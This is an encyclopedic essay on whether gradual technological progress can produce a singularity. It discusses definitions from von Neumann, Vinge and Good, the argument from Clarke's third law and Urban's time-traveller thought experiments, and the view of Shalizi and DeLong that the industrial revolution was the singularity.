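# Whether Gradual Technological Progress Can Produce a Singularity

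## What "singularity" means and what is in dispute

A technological singularity is a change in technology so deep that earlier ways of understanding or predicting human affairs stop working. The idea comes from mathematicians and science-fiction writers of the second half of the twentieth century, and most people who use the word today have artificial intelligence in mind. They disagree about what would cause a singularity. Some hold that it requires a transcendent event, a sudden and identifiable occurrence that changes human life in kind, usually the arrival of a machine more intelligent than any person. Others hold that ordinary progress can produce a singularity if it continues long enough, and a few think it already has. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "singularity" means, so this section discusses the meaning first.

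### From von Neumann to Vinge

The use of "singularity" for technology goes back at least to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of a mathematician who worked on the first electronic computers. Ulam, his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

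Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, in his own words, and gives no date or mechanism. "Essential singularity" has a technical meaning in mathematics: near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. Ulam may have meant this, or he may just have wanted a strong phrase.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, with the world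 passing "far beyond our understanding".

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) returned to Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He observed that von Neumann had used the word "singularity", "though it appears he is still thinking of normal progress". Vinge thought a singularity required minds greater than human.

If Vinge read the sentence correctly, the idea began with someone who thought that normal progress could lead to a singularity. In it, Ulam mentions only technology and ways of living, which favours Vinge's reading. But Ulam also records that von Neumann planned a theory of automata late in life and took a strong interest in the workings of the nervous system, so von Neumann had probably considered thinking machines too. One paraphrased sentence is too little evidence to settle what he believed. It does show that the broader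 idea, with no mention of superior minds, was in print a quarter of a century before Vinge's column.

### Three meanings

In one sense, taken from mathematics, a singularity is a finite date at which a growth curve goes to infinity. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates. In their formula, the population doubles every time the period left before Friday 13 November 2026 halves, and it becomes infinite on that date. A month beforehand, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the world's population was still finite, and it remained finite on the predicted date.

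The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The paper gave a margin of error of about five and a half years either way, so it is too early to reject the forecast on timing alone. The better reason to reject it is that population growth had left the predicted curve by the 1970s, as *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) notes.

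Hardly anyone who works with such curves expects a real infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies the mathematics of AI systems that help to build better AI systems, uses the word "singularity" only in its strict mathematical sense. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anybody in the field believes the quantity will become infinite. They expect the model to stop matching reality before the predicted date. On this view, the infinity is a useful warning that something the equation leaves out must become dominant first. Sandberg complains that people who take the mathematics literally have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical, which is a poor reason to dismiss it if nobody was predicting an infinity.

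Vinge's black hole comparison uses "singularity" in a different sense, to mean a horizon past which prediction fails. He thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate from real technology, had run into this horizon first and "felt an opaque wall across the future". Such a horizon depends on the gap between the forecaster and what is being forecast, and it requires no particular growth curve. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the strictest version with chess. To know where the computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win, so some broad outcomes may remain predictable even when the details are not.

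The remaining meaning is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, either a machine or an enhanced human that outdoes every human at intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a machine would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion", and Vinge put the arrival of such minds at the centre of his definition. Their arrival would be a cause of the change, while the horizon is a consequence and the curve is a shape the change might take. People easily confuse these meanings. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the singularity as the point at which innovation radically transforms society, and especially the point at which artificial intelligence outpaces human intelligence, but these could happen at different times.

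In 2005 Vinge gave a looser account of what he had borrowed from mathematics. He said a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing there need become infinite. For example, a graph of each number's distance from zero falls in a straight line to zero, then rises in a straight line. The graph has no gaps or jumps and never becomes infinite, but it has no defined slope at the corner, and someone who had studied only the left side would predict the right side wrongly. Vinge took a similar idea from physics, that of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

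This definition helps the case for gradual progress because it requires neither an infinity nor a sudden leap. But it is too broad, since trends often break (birth rates fall, a fuel goes out of use) and few of these breaks deserve to be called singularities. To be useful, the definition has to be limited to trends that people depend on to understand their own affairs, and Vinge's analogy gives no test for identifying them.

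Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity" and found three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to minds far beyond human ones. Yudkowsky arrived at the same three. Accelerating change is a weaker claim than growth that reaches infinity, because a quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year increases by a larger amount every year but is still finite at every date.

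Yudkowsky's main point was that the modest versions of these ideas support one another while the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might predict the world of 2099 by extending the present trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This prediction assumes that the future beyond the horizon is predictable and that the smarter designers will not change the pace of the trend. Believers in the horizon reject the first assumption, and believers in the intelligence explosion reject the second.

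### How people use the word now

AISafety.info, an introductory guide to AI risks, describes the term as inconsistent and now little used by AI safety researchers. Company leaders still use it. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who in February 2025 placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", and OpenAI head Sam Altman, who wrote that June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

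In July 2026 Altman went further, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). By December he had softened the claim, saying on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026).

A singularity can't have begun months ago and still be about to begin, unless the word has changed its meaning between the two claims. The two news reports suggest that it had, at least for their readers. ABC News explained the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Sanders explained it as a turning point at which AI advances too fast for humans to control and understand, and added that it has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman's worry in December was close to the horizon meaning, since he wanted limits on AI so that people could still "make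 good predictions about the future". His remarks are therefore weak evidence about whether a singularity has begun. They strongly suggest that such a claim means little until the speaker says what would count as a singularity.

### How long the passage takes

"Takeoff," the term Altman uses, refers to the passage through the singularity. In 2005, Vinge distinguished two kinds by their length. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may dispute exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff happens very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors. Vinge compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and found it much harder to be hopeful about a hard takeoff than a soft one.

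Of the writers on the subject, Vinge insisted most firmly that a singularity requires greater-than-human intelligence, but he did not require that intelligence to arrive quickly. He counted both fast and slow transitions as ways of passing through the singularity. A reader can accept his requirement and still expect such an intelligence to emerge over a decade, with no agreed date of arrival.

### Three questions inside one

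Whether gradual progress can produce a singularity is hard to answer because people use "gradual" to rule out different things. It helps to ask separately whether the change must be fast, whether it must cross a threshold into something different in kind, and whether the people living through it must notice.

Whether a change is fast depends on the timescale used to judge it. Sandberg lists possible timescales ranging from those of computers, through the time it takes to develop new hardware and the length of a human life, to those of history. A change that takes a century is slow for the people living through it but very quick compared with the hundred thousand years in which, as Yudkowsky put it, humans have been the smartest intelligences on the planet. People also often confuse slow change with smooth change. AISafety.info gives the example of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who predicts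 a "slow takeoff" that nevertheless ends in extremely rapid growth. Such a takeoff is gradual in the sense that it has no sudden jumps.

A threshold is a level of ability that makes a difference in kind once something passes it, whether quickly or slowly. Sandberg describes a case, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which nothing accelerates. Human ability stays level, while machine ability starts far below it, rises by the same amount each year, and eventually overtakes it. People are poor judges of differences among abilities well below their own, so the machines seem to stand still for a long time and then shoot past, even though their progress is steady. The case does not establish whether this crossing matters as much as its name suggests.

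Whether people would notice a singularity depends on what they compare the present with and how soon they get used to change. Vinge expected the idea of the singularity to seem increasingly important until it became commonplace, but thought the event itself might "still be a great surprise". A surprise fits a hard takeoff, but in a soft one people might argue for years over whether anything had happened.

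An invented case shows how the answers can differ. An island uses a computer program to draw up its yearly plan for harvests, building and trade. The program also writes an explanation of its reasons, which is one page long in the first year and grows by a page each year. The island's best reader can check only forty pages before the plan is due, and checks every page for the first forty years. In the forty-first year, the reader looks over most of the explanation and approves the plan because the earlier ones were sound. The islanders carry on as before. Their grandchildren see nothing odd in living under plans that nobody on the island could assess or could have foreseen.

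The change was slow, at a page a year, but it crossed a threshold when the islanders lost the ability to check their plans and began trusting them instead. Almost nobody noticed. Someone who thinks a singularity must be sudden will conclude that the island never had one, while someone who thinks crossing the threshold is enough can date it to the forty-first year. A third person might object that losing this ability is too small a change to count as a singularity, whether it happened gradually or suddenly.

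Four positions give different answers to the three questions. One holds that today's technology would look like magic to people of earlier centuries, and takes their imagined astonishment as a sign of a singularity. A closely related position is that the singularity has already happened. The SF Encyclopedia mentions writers for whom present life, with its internet and mobile phones, is beyond anything that past versions of the same culture could have predicted. Vinge holds that there is no singularity without greater-than-human intelligence, however impressive the technology. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a 2005 definition by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who called the singularity "a future period" of very rapid and irreversible change, which makes it a stretch of time that people can enter by steps.

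## Whether technology that looks like magic is a sign of a singularity

One argument that ordinary progress can produce a singularity is that today's technology would look like magic to people of earlier centuries. According to this argument, no single event separates their world from the present one, so steady improvement must have been enough. The argument is based on a maxim by the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and two more recent thought experiments about visitors from the past.

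### Clarke's third law

Clarke's third law is "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." People usually cite *Profiles of the Future*, his 1962 book about the limits of the possible, but the law isn't in the first edition. A blogger at Why Evolution Is True (2014) searched the relevant chapter of a library copy and didn't find it. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, Clarke first published it in a letter to *Science* on 19 January 1968, then added it to the 1973 revision of the book in a footnote. Clarke explained there, half-jokingly, that the French edition had labelled another of his remarks a second law, so he accepted the label, added a third, and stopped because three had been enough for Newton.

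The 1968 letter was about UFOs. Clarke expected interstellar travel to be a fairly simple engineering problem within two or three centuries of achieving controlled nuclear fusion, and found it mysterious that no genuine alien craft had turned up. In the letter, he presumably meant the law to warn sceptics that a craft that seems to defy physics may only be following principles that nobody on Earth has discovered.

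The footnote that states the law belongs to a chapter about forecasters who declare things impossible. A website reprinted most of the chapter as *Arthur C. Clarke* (Clarke, 2017). One of these forecasters was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever know the chemical makeup of the stars. He was soon proved wrong by the spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light. Comte had reasoned well from the facts he had, and Clarke did not blame him for not foreseeing an instrument that nobody could have imagined. Clarke concluded that a picture of the future that leaves out unforeseeable discoveries will be wrong. He was likewise writing about the limits of prediction, and did not propose the law as a way to date a turning point in history.

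In the chapter, Clarke also imagined showing modern machines to Benjamin Franklin, Galileo, Leonardo da Vinci and Archimedes. He thought the materials and workmanship of a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine or a helicopter would amaze them, but all four would soon see how the machine worked. A computer, a nuclear reactor or a radar set would baffle them because they lacked the ideas needed to explain it.

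In Clarke's view, even a simple technology could look like magic. The early atomic bomb, in outline, worked by pushing two pieces of uranium together quickly. A physicist in 1890 would have called this magic and could have explained exactly why it was nonsense, because the bomb released more than a million times the energy that the strongest chemical reaction could supply.

### Visitors from the past

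Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why, turned the idea into a unit of measurement. In January 2015 Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, imagined fetching a man from 1750 and showing him cars, recorded music, live sport from a thousand miles away and a "magical wizard rectangle" that takes pictures and draws maps. Urban thought the man might actually die of shock. He then asked how far forward other people would have to travel for the same effect, and called that distance a Die Progress Unit. The post, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted, has these cases:

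| Visitor comes from | Visitor arrives in | Years between | Urban's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A time before fire and language | 12,000 BC | More than 100,000 | Dies |
| 24,000 BC | 12,000 BC | 12,000 | Shrugs |
| 12,000 BC | 1750 | About 13,750 | Dies |
| 1500 | 1750 | 250 | Shocked, but survives |
| 1750 | 2015 | 265 | Dies |

One unit took more than 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years after the start of farming (Urban rounded this figure; his dates are nearly 14,000 years apart), and a couple of centuries after industrialisation. Urban added that if Ray Kurzweil was right about accelerating progress, 2030 might be as far beyond 2015 as 2015 was beyond 1750. In a later lecture reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he used George Washington as the visitor from 1750 and Leonardo as the survivor from 1500.

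In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman declared that the takeoff had started and imagined how a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would see life today. The farmer would see plenty of food and "unimaginable luxuries", and would conclude that many people now have fake jobs and are playing games to amuse themselves. Altman hoped that the jobs of a thousand years from now would look just as fake to people today, and had no doubt that they would feel important to the people doing them.

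This farmer is judging a way of life rather than marveling at a device, and he is not obviously wrong about it. In one respect he is a better example than Urban's man, because a singularity is supposed to change human affairs and not only gadgets. But he is a strange example of a breakdown in understanding, because he has grasped that people no longer need to spend their days growing food, which is a large part of what changed between his time and ours.

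### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from magic runs as follows.

1. Today's technology would look like magic to people of earlier centuries.
2. If a society's technology would look like magic to earlier people, a singularity has taken place between their time and that society's.
3. So a singularity has taken place between their time and today. And since no transcendent event happened in between, a singularity can come about without one.

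This argument draws on Clarke, Urban and Altman, but none of them makes it in full. Urban used his unit to show that progress is speeding up, and said he would mostly avoid the word "singularity" because it was confusing. Altman thinks a singularity can happen "bit by bit", but his main reason is that people get used to each wonder as it comes, which is a different argument.

Michael Lorrey probably comes closest to treating technology that looks like magic as a sign of a singularity. He was a member of the Extropians, an email list of technology enthusiasts who discussed Vernor Vinge's ideas in September 1998. A selection from that discussion opens with a post by Hal Finney, another list member (Finney 1998). Lorrey wrote that some people then alive must find internet civilisation incomprehensible, and that "To them, we are already beyond the singularity event horizon as they see it."

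The conclusion follows if the premises are true and no transcendent event happened between 1750 and 2015. None did in Vinge's sense, the arrival of minds greater than human, though some writers would count the industrial revolution. So the argument depends on its two premises, and one is weaker than the other.

### Whether the technology would look like magic

The claim that today's technology would look like magic to earlier people can mean that it would astonish them or that they couldn't understand it. Clarke distinguished the two when he advised would-be forecasters to imagine themselves in 1900 and ask how much present technology would be "not merely incredible, but incomprehensible" to the best scientists of the time.

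It is hard to doubt that some modern devices would astonish a visitor from the past, but not all of them would, and some visitors would be less surprised than others. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century English friar, described ships that one man could steer at great speed, chariots that moved without animals, and flying machines with artificial wings. An airliner would surely have impressed Bacon, but he could have understood it as a flying machine, an idea he already had.

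*Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) includes two lists from the 1999 edition of Clarke's book. The first is of things people had imagined for hundreds or thousands of years, such as flying machines, submarines and spaceships, and the second is of things nobody foresaw much in advance, such as X-rays, photography and sound recording. Technology from the second list is much more likely to look like magic.

Incomprehension is harder to establish. A man who dies of shock on arrival hasn't shown that he can't understand the technology, because nobody has explained it to him yet. Gizmodo's *Technology isn't Magic* argues that Clarke's third law is wrong for most definitions of magic, and that objection has some merit here. Someone who thinks a phone is a spirit in a box is mistaken about the phone, but the question that matters is whether an explanation could correct the mistake.

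We can accept the first premise here if "magic" means astonishment, "technology" means some technology, not all, and nobody has had time to explain it. But the second premise then has to be that astonishment is a sign of a singularity, which is harder to defend.

### Magic depends on who is looking

Whether a device looks like magic depends on what the observer knows. The same device stops looking like magic once the observer is better educated. Bacon seems to have noticed this. *Clarke's Third Law*, a University of Warwick survey of the theme in science fiction, quotes his remark that the unlearned take many secrets of art and nature for magic. The survey also describes Mark Twain's 1889 novel *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, in which a nineteenth-century engineer lands in Arthur's England and sets himself up as a wizard. The court takes his feats for wizardry, while Twain's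 readers recognize them as ordinary engineering.

The observer does not even have to live at another time. Lorrey's people who find the internet incomprehensible were alive when he wrote. If looking like magic marks a singularity, then a singularity lies between two people living on the same day, which is not what anyone means by the word. (The writer Damien Broderick replied on the list that this must be why such people call internet enthusiasts geeks and nerds. Failing to follow a technology doesn't always produce awe.)

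Technology can also look like magic to people who live long after it was made. In *The Ship Who Won*, a 1994 novel by Anne McCaffrey and Jody Lynn Nye that the Warwick survey discusses, a society of mages throws lightning bolts using ancient objects of power. The objects draw on an old alien weather-control machine, which seems magical because the mages have forgotten it is a machine, rather than because technology has advanced. The story is fiction, but it is coherent, which is enough to show that technology that looks like magic need not follow a great advance.

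The visitor's shock reflects the gap between his knowledge and that of people in 2015, but the size of that gap doesn't show when the changes happened. Suppose that in one history inventors produced everything between 1750 and 2015 at an even pace, while in another they produced nothing for 264 years and then everything in a single week. Urban's man would see the same cars and smartphones in both, and would die of shock in both. Because he skipped the period in dispute, his death can't show whether a singularity came gradually or suddenly.

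Lorrey also concluded that if the horizon depends on who is looking, and people see further as they advance, then nobody ever reaches the singularity because it "is ALWAYS in the future". That fits badly with the argument from magic, which needs a singularity that has already occurred. On Lorrey's view, people today have passed the singularity from some viewpoints but not others, and it has no position independent of a viewpoint.

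A defender of the argument might correctly answer that Vinge's singularity also depends on the observer. Vinge wrote in the 1998 discussion that people who had been enhanced themselves "might take it in stride". Dependence on the observer therefore doesn't distinguish the two views. Vinge thought the difference was whether teaching could close the gap.

### Any long stretch of progress passes

Urban defined his unit as however far forward in time a person has to travel to reach a fatal level of progress. If progress continues without limit, there will always be such a distance. In a world where people make one modest invention every ten years forever, a visitor who jumps ahead ten years will notice little, but one who jumps ahead fifty thousand years will find five thousand strange things and may well collapse. This world passes the test even though its progress never speeds up, and nobody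 would say it had gone through a singularity.

The test is also too easy to pass over short periods. In the foreword to the 1999 edition, Clarke named the word processor as his favourite proof of the third law. In 1962, he would have believed that a book-sized object would one day hold a whole library, but he would have protested that no imaginable technology could let it find any word in an instant and show it in dozens of typefaces. He remembered machines that cast type from molten lead and front pages that took two strong men to lift. Within 37 years, word processing had exceeded what even an unusually good forecaster thought possible.

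Some of his other examples involve an even shorter gap between the observer and the technology. He thought that as late as 1940 almost all scientists would have laughed at the idea of releasing atomic energy by bringing two pieces of metal together, but the United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945. He also said that the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin called X-rays a hoax when they were new, a case with no gap at all.

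If technology that looks like magic to a visitor from the past marks a singularity, there was one around 1895, another around 1945 and another when offices bought word processors. There were also singularities after fire and after farming. The dates depend on when the visitor starts, since someone from 1760 would need to travel a little further forward than someone from 1750. Gradual change can eventually make technology look like magic, just as a person walking away from home eventually loses sight of the chimney without necessarily crossing a border.

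A defender of gradual singularities could accept all this and say that singularities are common. That position is consistent and makes the conclusion true, but no longer interesting. If every long period of progress contains a singularity, the claim that ordinary progress can produce one means only that a lot of progress is possible.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge raised a deeper objection, which would apply even if a visitor were shocked in exactly the right way and at the right date. He made it in a podcast interview, which Kirtley (2012) announced in *Wired's Geek's Guide to the Galaxy Podcast Interviews Vernor Vinge* and Lightspeed transcribed in *Vernor Vinge*. Vinge said that past inventions had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, someone could explain the present world to him, and he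 would "come up to speed in a day or two" and probably enjoy himself, whereas nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

Vinge recalled making this observation on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982, and thought the comparison with a black hole probably occurred to him while he was talking there. So the contrast seems to have been part of the idea from the start. In the 1998 discussion he used it to explain why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". To him, "horizon" suggested the technological horizons of the past, which the human mind was flexible enough to accommodate. He expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee (or a goldfish) and a human.

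For the argument from magic, this means that the shock of seeing technology that looks like magic wears off, unlike a goldfish's incomprehension. Twain is an apt example because he wrote *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, in which an engineer passes for a wizard. The engineer's feats look like wizardry only to people who have not learned how he does them but could learn.

Clarke wrote that nobody born before the twentieth century, whatever their education or intelligence, would have the mental framework to accommodate electron beams and transistors. That would include Twain, who was born in 1835. Clarke's claim shows that a demonstration would not be enough, but not that instruction would fail. He described a person who meets the device with no preparation, and every child today starts in that state, because nobody is born with a concept of the electron. Some children acquire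 one at school, and there is no reason to think that a clever adult of 1835 or 1750 couldn't do the same, given a patient teacher and more than two days.

Urban seems to accept Vinge's distinction, since he illustrates change beyond human understanding with a chimpanzee rather than the time traveller. In the second half of his essay, quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he placed species on a staircase of intelligence and imagined a machine two steps above humans. People could never understand what it did, "even if the machine tried to explain it", just as a chimpanzee can't understand that skyscrapers are built. The Die Progress Unit measures something different. The man from 1750 is on the same step as his hosts, so if he survived the shock, they could explain to him what he had seen.

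"A day or two" is an untested guess. But the general claim that people adapt has better support than Urban's claim that the shock would kill them, because people do move between very different technological worlds within a single lifetime, and they learn. Clarke, for example, went from molten lead to Microsoft Word and was delighted.

### What the shrinking intervals show

Proponents have a good reply to the complaint that any long stretch of progress passes the test. They can concede this and say that their evidence is the shortening of the stretches in Urban's cases, rather than the shock itself. In the world with one invention every ten years, a visitor would never need less time to be shocked than earlier visitors did. In Urban's history, the time needed falls from more than 100,000 years to about 13,750, a roughly sevenfold drop, and then to 265, a roughly fiftyfold drop.

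This is the strongest part of the argument, and it is evidence that change has sped up over the long run. Few people would deny that more changed between 1750 and 2015 than between 1500 and 1750. But the numbers can't support a precise claim, because they are three guesses about imaginary deaths, and Urban chose two of his dates, 12,000 BC and 1750, to fall just before farming and industry began.

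Even if the intervals were exact, it would also be unclear what sort of acceleration they show. Suppose technology grows exponentially, doubling every century. If a visitor dies on finding technology eight times as advanced as at home, the interval is always 300 years, the time three doublings take. If instead the visitor dies on finding seven more units of technology than at home, the interval shrinks. Going from 1 unit to 8 takes 300 years, from 8 to 15 about 91, and from 15 to 22 about 55. So the same exponential growth gives constant or shrinking intervals, depending on whether people are shocked by ratios or by amounts, and nobody knows which.

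Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned the most recent comparison in the series. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) called Urban's claim that the world changed more between 1985 and 2015 than in the previous thirty years "heavily debated". He wrote that it might be true of information technology but false of energy and transport, and that several writers, including Tyler Cowen, Peter Thiel and Robert Gordon, had argued that innovation in general was slowing down. Others disputed their arguments, and Muehlhauser thought that most of what Urban said did not depend on who was right. The debate he described covered the period only up to 2015, so it has no bearing on AI since then. It does show that after a couple of centuries of obvious acceleration, informed people can disagree for decades about whether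 the acceleration is continuing.

One possible threshold is the point at which the intervals become shorter than a human life, because then everyone who grows old can experience the shock that only a time traveller could before. *The Shape of the Future*, the Harvard Crimson's review of the first edition of Clarke's book, made nearly this point. It said that two or three generations earlier a person could be born and die "in essentially the same world", but by the early 1960s people had to expect to die in a different world from the one they were born into.

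That is a difference in kind, and it came about gradually, without superhuman minds. It is probably the strongest candidate for a singularity under the argument from magic. But as far as one can tell, the people who lived through the change understood their affairs about as well afterward as before, though they had to keep learning into old age, which is tiring. Acceleration of this sort means that someone like Twain would need his two days of lessons more often, but it would not leave him as unable to learn from them as a goldfish.

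### Understanding comes in degrees

Another reply disputes the goldfish comparison. Finney pointed out in 1998 that insects get on fairly well with humans. A butterfly's habit of avoiding large animals helps it escape people with nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around humans. None of these insects understands human life as a whole, but each has a working model of the part that matters to it. Finney inferred that people might predict some behaviour of far greater minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts. On this view, there is no sharp line between what can and can't be understood.

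The scale has no obvious top either. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. If so, being up to speed can't require Twain to understand all the technology around him. After two days he could presumably use a phone and follow the news. He couldn't design a chip, but almost no one else can either. He would be as up to speed as an ordinary citizen, who relies on many things that other people understand.

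This reply supports the gradual view better than the one about intervals does. If understanding comes in degrees, it can be lost gradually. One can imagine a society in which, each decade, a smaller share of what matters can be explained to an intelligent person who is willing to listen. The old ways of understanding could stop working without any event to mark the point at which they did, and nothing in Vinge's contrast rules this out.

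Still, the reply keeps the conclusion but gives up the second premise. The test is now how much a willing learner could be taught, rather than whether the technology looks like magic. By that test, it is doubtful that a singularity happened between 1750 and 2015, because people still understand the 747. No one person knows all of it, but for each part, someone knows it and could explain it to the others.

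Understanding can vary by degrees both among creatures with language and among those without it, and there may still be a very large difference between the two groups. Twain can ask his host questions, and when he misunderstands something, he can say what he thinks is going on and his host can correct him. A goldfish can learn to come to the surface at feeding time, but no one can tell it why it is getting Tuesday's food and not Monday's.

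### A phone, a vaccine and a proof in 1750

The differences are easier to see if we imagine explaining several things to one visitor, a curious, well-read Londoner from 1750.

A smartphone would astonish her most, but nearly all its uses would be familiar. She knows letters, portraits, maps, clocks and almanacs, and would quickly see the point of having them in one object. She would need longer to learn how it works. In 1747 the experimenter William Watson had already sent an electric shock across the Thames along a wire, so a teacher could start there and move on to signals, then wireless signals, then millions of tiny switches. She could test much of this by walking into the next room and ringing her host. Although the smartphone is the device that looks most like magic, she could use it within a day and understand it in outline within months.

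A vaccine would hardly astonish her. Londoners had been inoculating against smallpox since 1721, by deliberately giving people what they hoped would be a mild case. It might take an afternoon to explain to her that invisible living things cause the disease, and that a harmless relative of the smallpox germ protects as well as the real one and much more safely. She would not see the vaccine work, because the patient simply would not fall ill. Yet smallpox vaccination ended one of the major causes of death of her age, and changed human life more than most phones have. How magical a technology looks is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes human life.

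The last item is a computer-written proof of a theorem about prime numbers, ten million lines long. AI systems produced proofs on this scale in 2026. To her it would look like a dull book. Prime numbers were familiar to anyone who had read Euclid, so with some lessons she might understand the theorem's statement. She could also learn the rules by which each line follows from earlier ones, and check any line she liked. But she could not read the whole proof, because at a line a minute for ten hours a day, it would take her about 46 years.

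A mathematician today would need the same 46 years as the visitor from 1750, so the 276 years between them make almost no difference. Both would have to trust a program that checks the steps, and both could learn how that program works. They are still some way from the goldfish's position, because every line is open to inspection and someone may yet find a short proof that people can follow. But the existing proof is the only one of the three items that no living person has followed from beginning to end, and it is also the one least likely to astonish the visitor.

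## The view that the singularity already happened

Some writers argue that ordinary progress has already produced a singularity, and they point to the industrial revolution. Historians know a good deal about how people worked, earned and travelled before and after it, so this claim is easier to check than a guess about whether a visitor from 1750 would die of shock today.

### Shalizi's checklist

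In a much-discussed short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the Carnegie Mellon statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) wrote that the singularity has happened, that people call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that "It was over by the close of 1918." (In physics, an event's past light cone contains everything that could have influenced it.) He called this view a "semi-crank pet notion". He then listed six things that people expect of a singularity and said that all six had happened, mostly without giving evidence. Some of these claims are easier to defend than others.

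Shalizi began with technology that grows exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses can't extrapolate it far. Auguste Comte's mistake about the stars is a good example. But people had always failed to foresee inventions, so such failures don't distinguish the nineteenth century from earlier ones. Ordinary life provides better evidence. The economic historian Brad DeLong's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) observes that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. People relied on that regularity to plan their families' lives. A weaver in 1500 who expected his great-grandchildren to do similar work with similar tools would usually have been right, but by 1800 that expectation was badly wrong.

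Shalizi also counted a disorienting change in how people live, think and organise themselves among the things that had already happened. The social sciences are a sign of how disorienting it was. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), describes them as a product of the shocks that the industrial revolution caused. People presumably needed new disciplines to make sense of their own societies because the old ways of understanding them had failed.

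Shalizi's claim that age-old limits of space and time ended is easy to accept. In the 1850s steamships carried news across the Atlantic in about ten days, and from 1866 a telegraph cable carried it in minutes. The "fusion of humanity and machines" is harder to accept, especially the claim that people embraced it. A mill hand who had to keep pace with a power loom was in some sense part of a machine, but only during working hours, and some textile workers smashed machines.

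The most original part of the list concerns vast, inhuman systems that process information and control people, by which Shalizi meant markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and a buyer can act on it without knowing the rest. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade, and they kept the difference. Farmers felt that someone was robbing them but had trouble explaining how.

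The last item Shalizi ticked off his list was these systems' "implacable drive" to expand. He apologised for the word "drive", because he thought markets and bureaucracies calculate ceaselessly without being intelligent in the way people experience intelligence. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, he added that these systems run on human beings, and he counted AI language models as recent and still minor members of the same family.

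In 2010 he held that the singularity was over by 1918, but in 2026 he and Farrell wrote that it "began two centuries ago" and treated AI as another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution". The newer version is probably more accurate, since much of the world industrialised after 1918. But it is also harder to test, because if the singularity can last more than two hundred years and include each new technology as a further stage, it is unclear what future development would fall outside it.

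### Work and income before and after

DeLong's version is about the work people do each day. In a preface to a later reissue of his post, he dated "the real singularity in human history" to 1776 to 1914. Before then, most people farmed, herded, wove, dug or built by hand. In today's rich cities few people do any of this, and those who still farm or build do it mostly by controlling machines.

In the United States, farms employed 90 percent of workers in 1790 and employ less than 2 percent now, according to HumanProgress' *The Changing Nature of Work*. England and Wales had 9 million people in 1800 and 32 million in 1900, but no more farm workers at the end of the century than at the start, as DeLong notes in *England ca. 1900 as the Only True Steampower-Industrial Society EVAR*. (They managed this partly by exporting manufactured goods to pay for food.)

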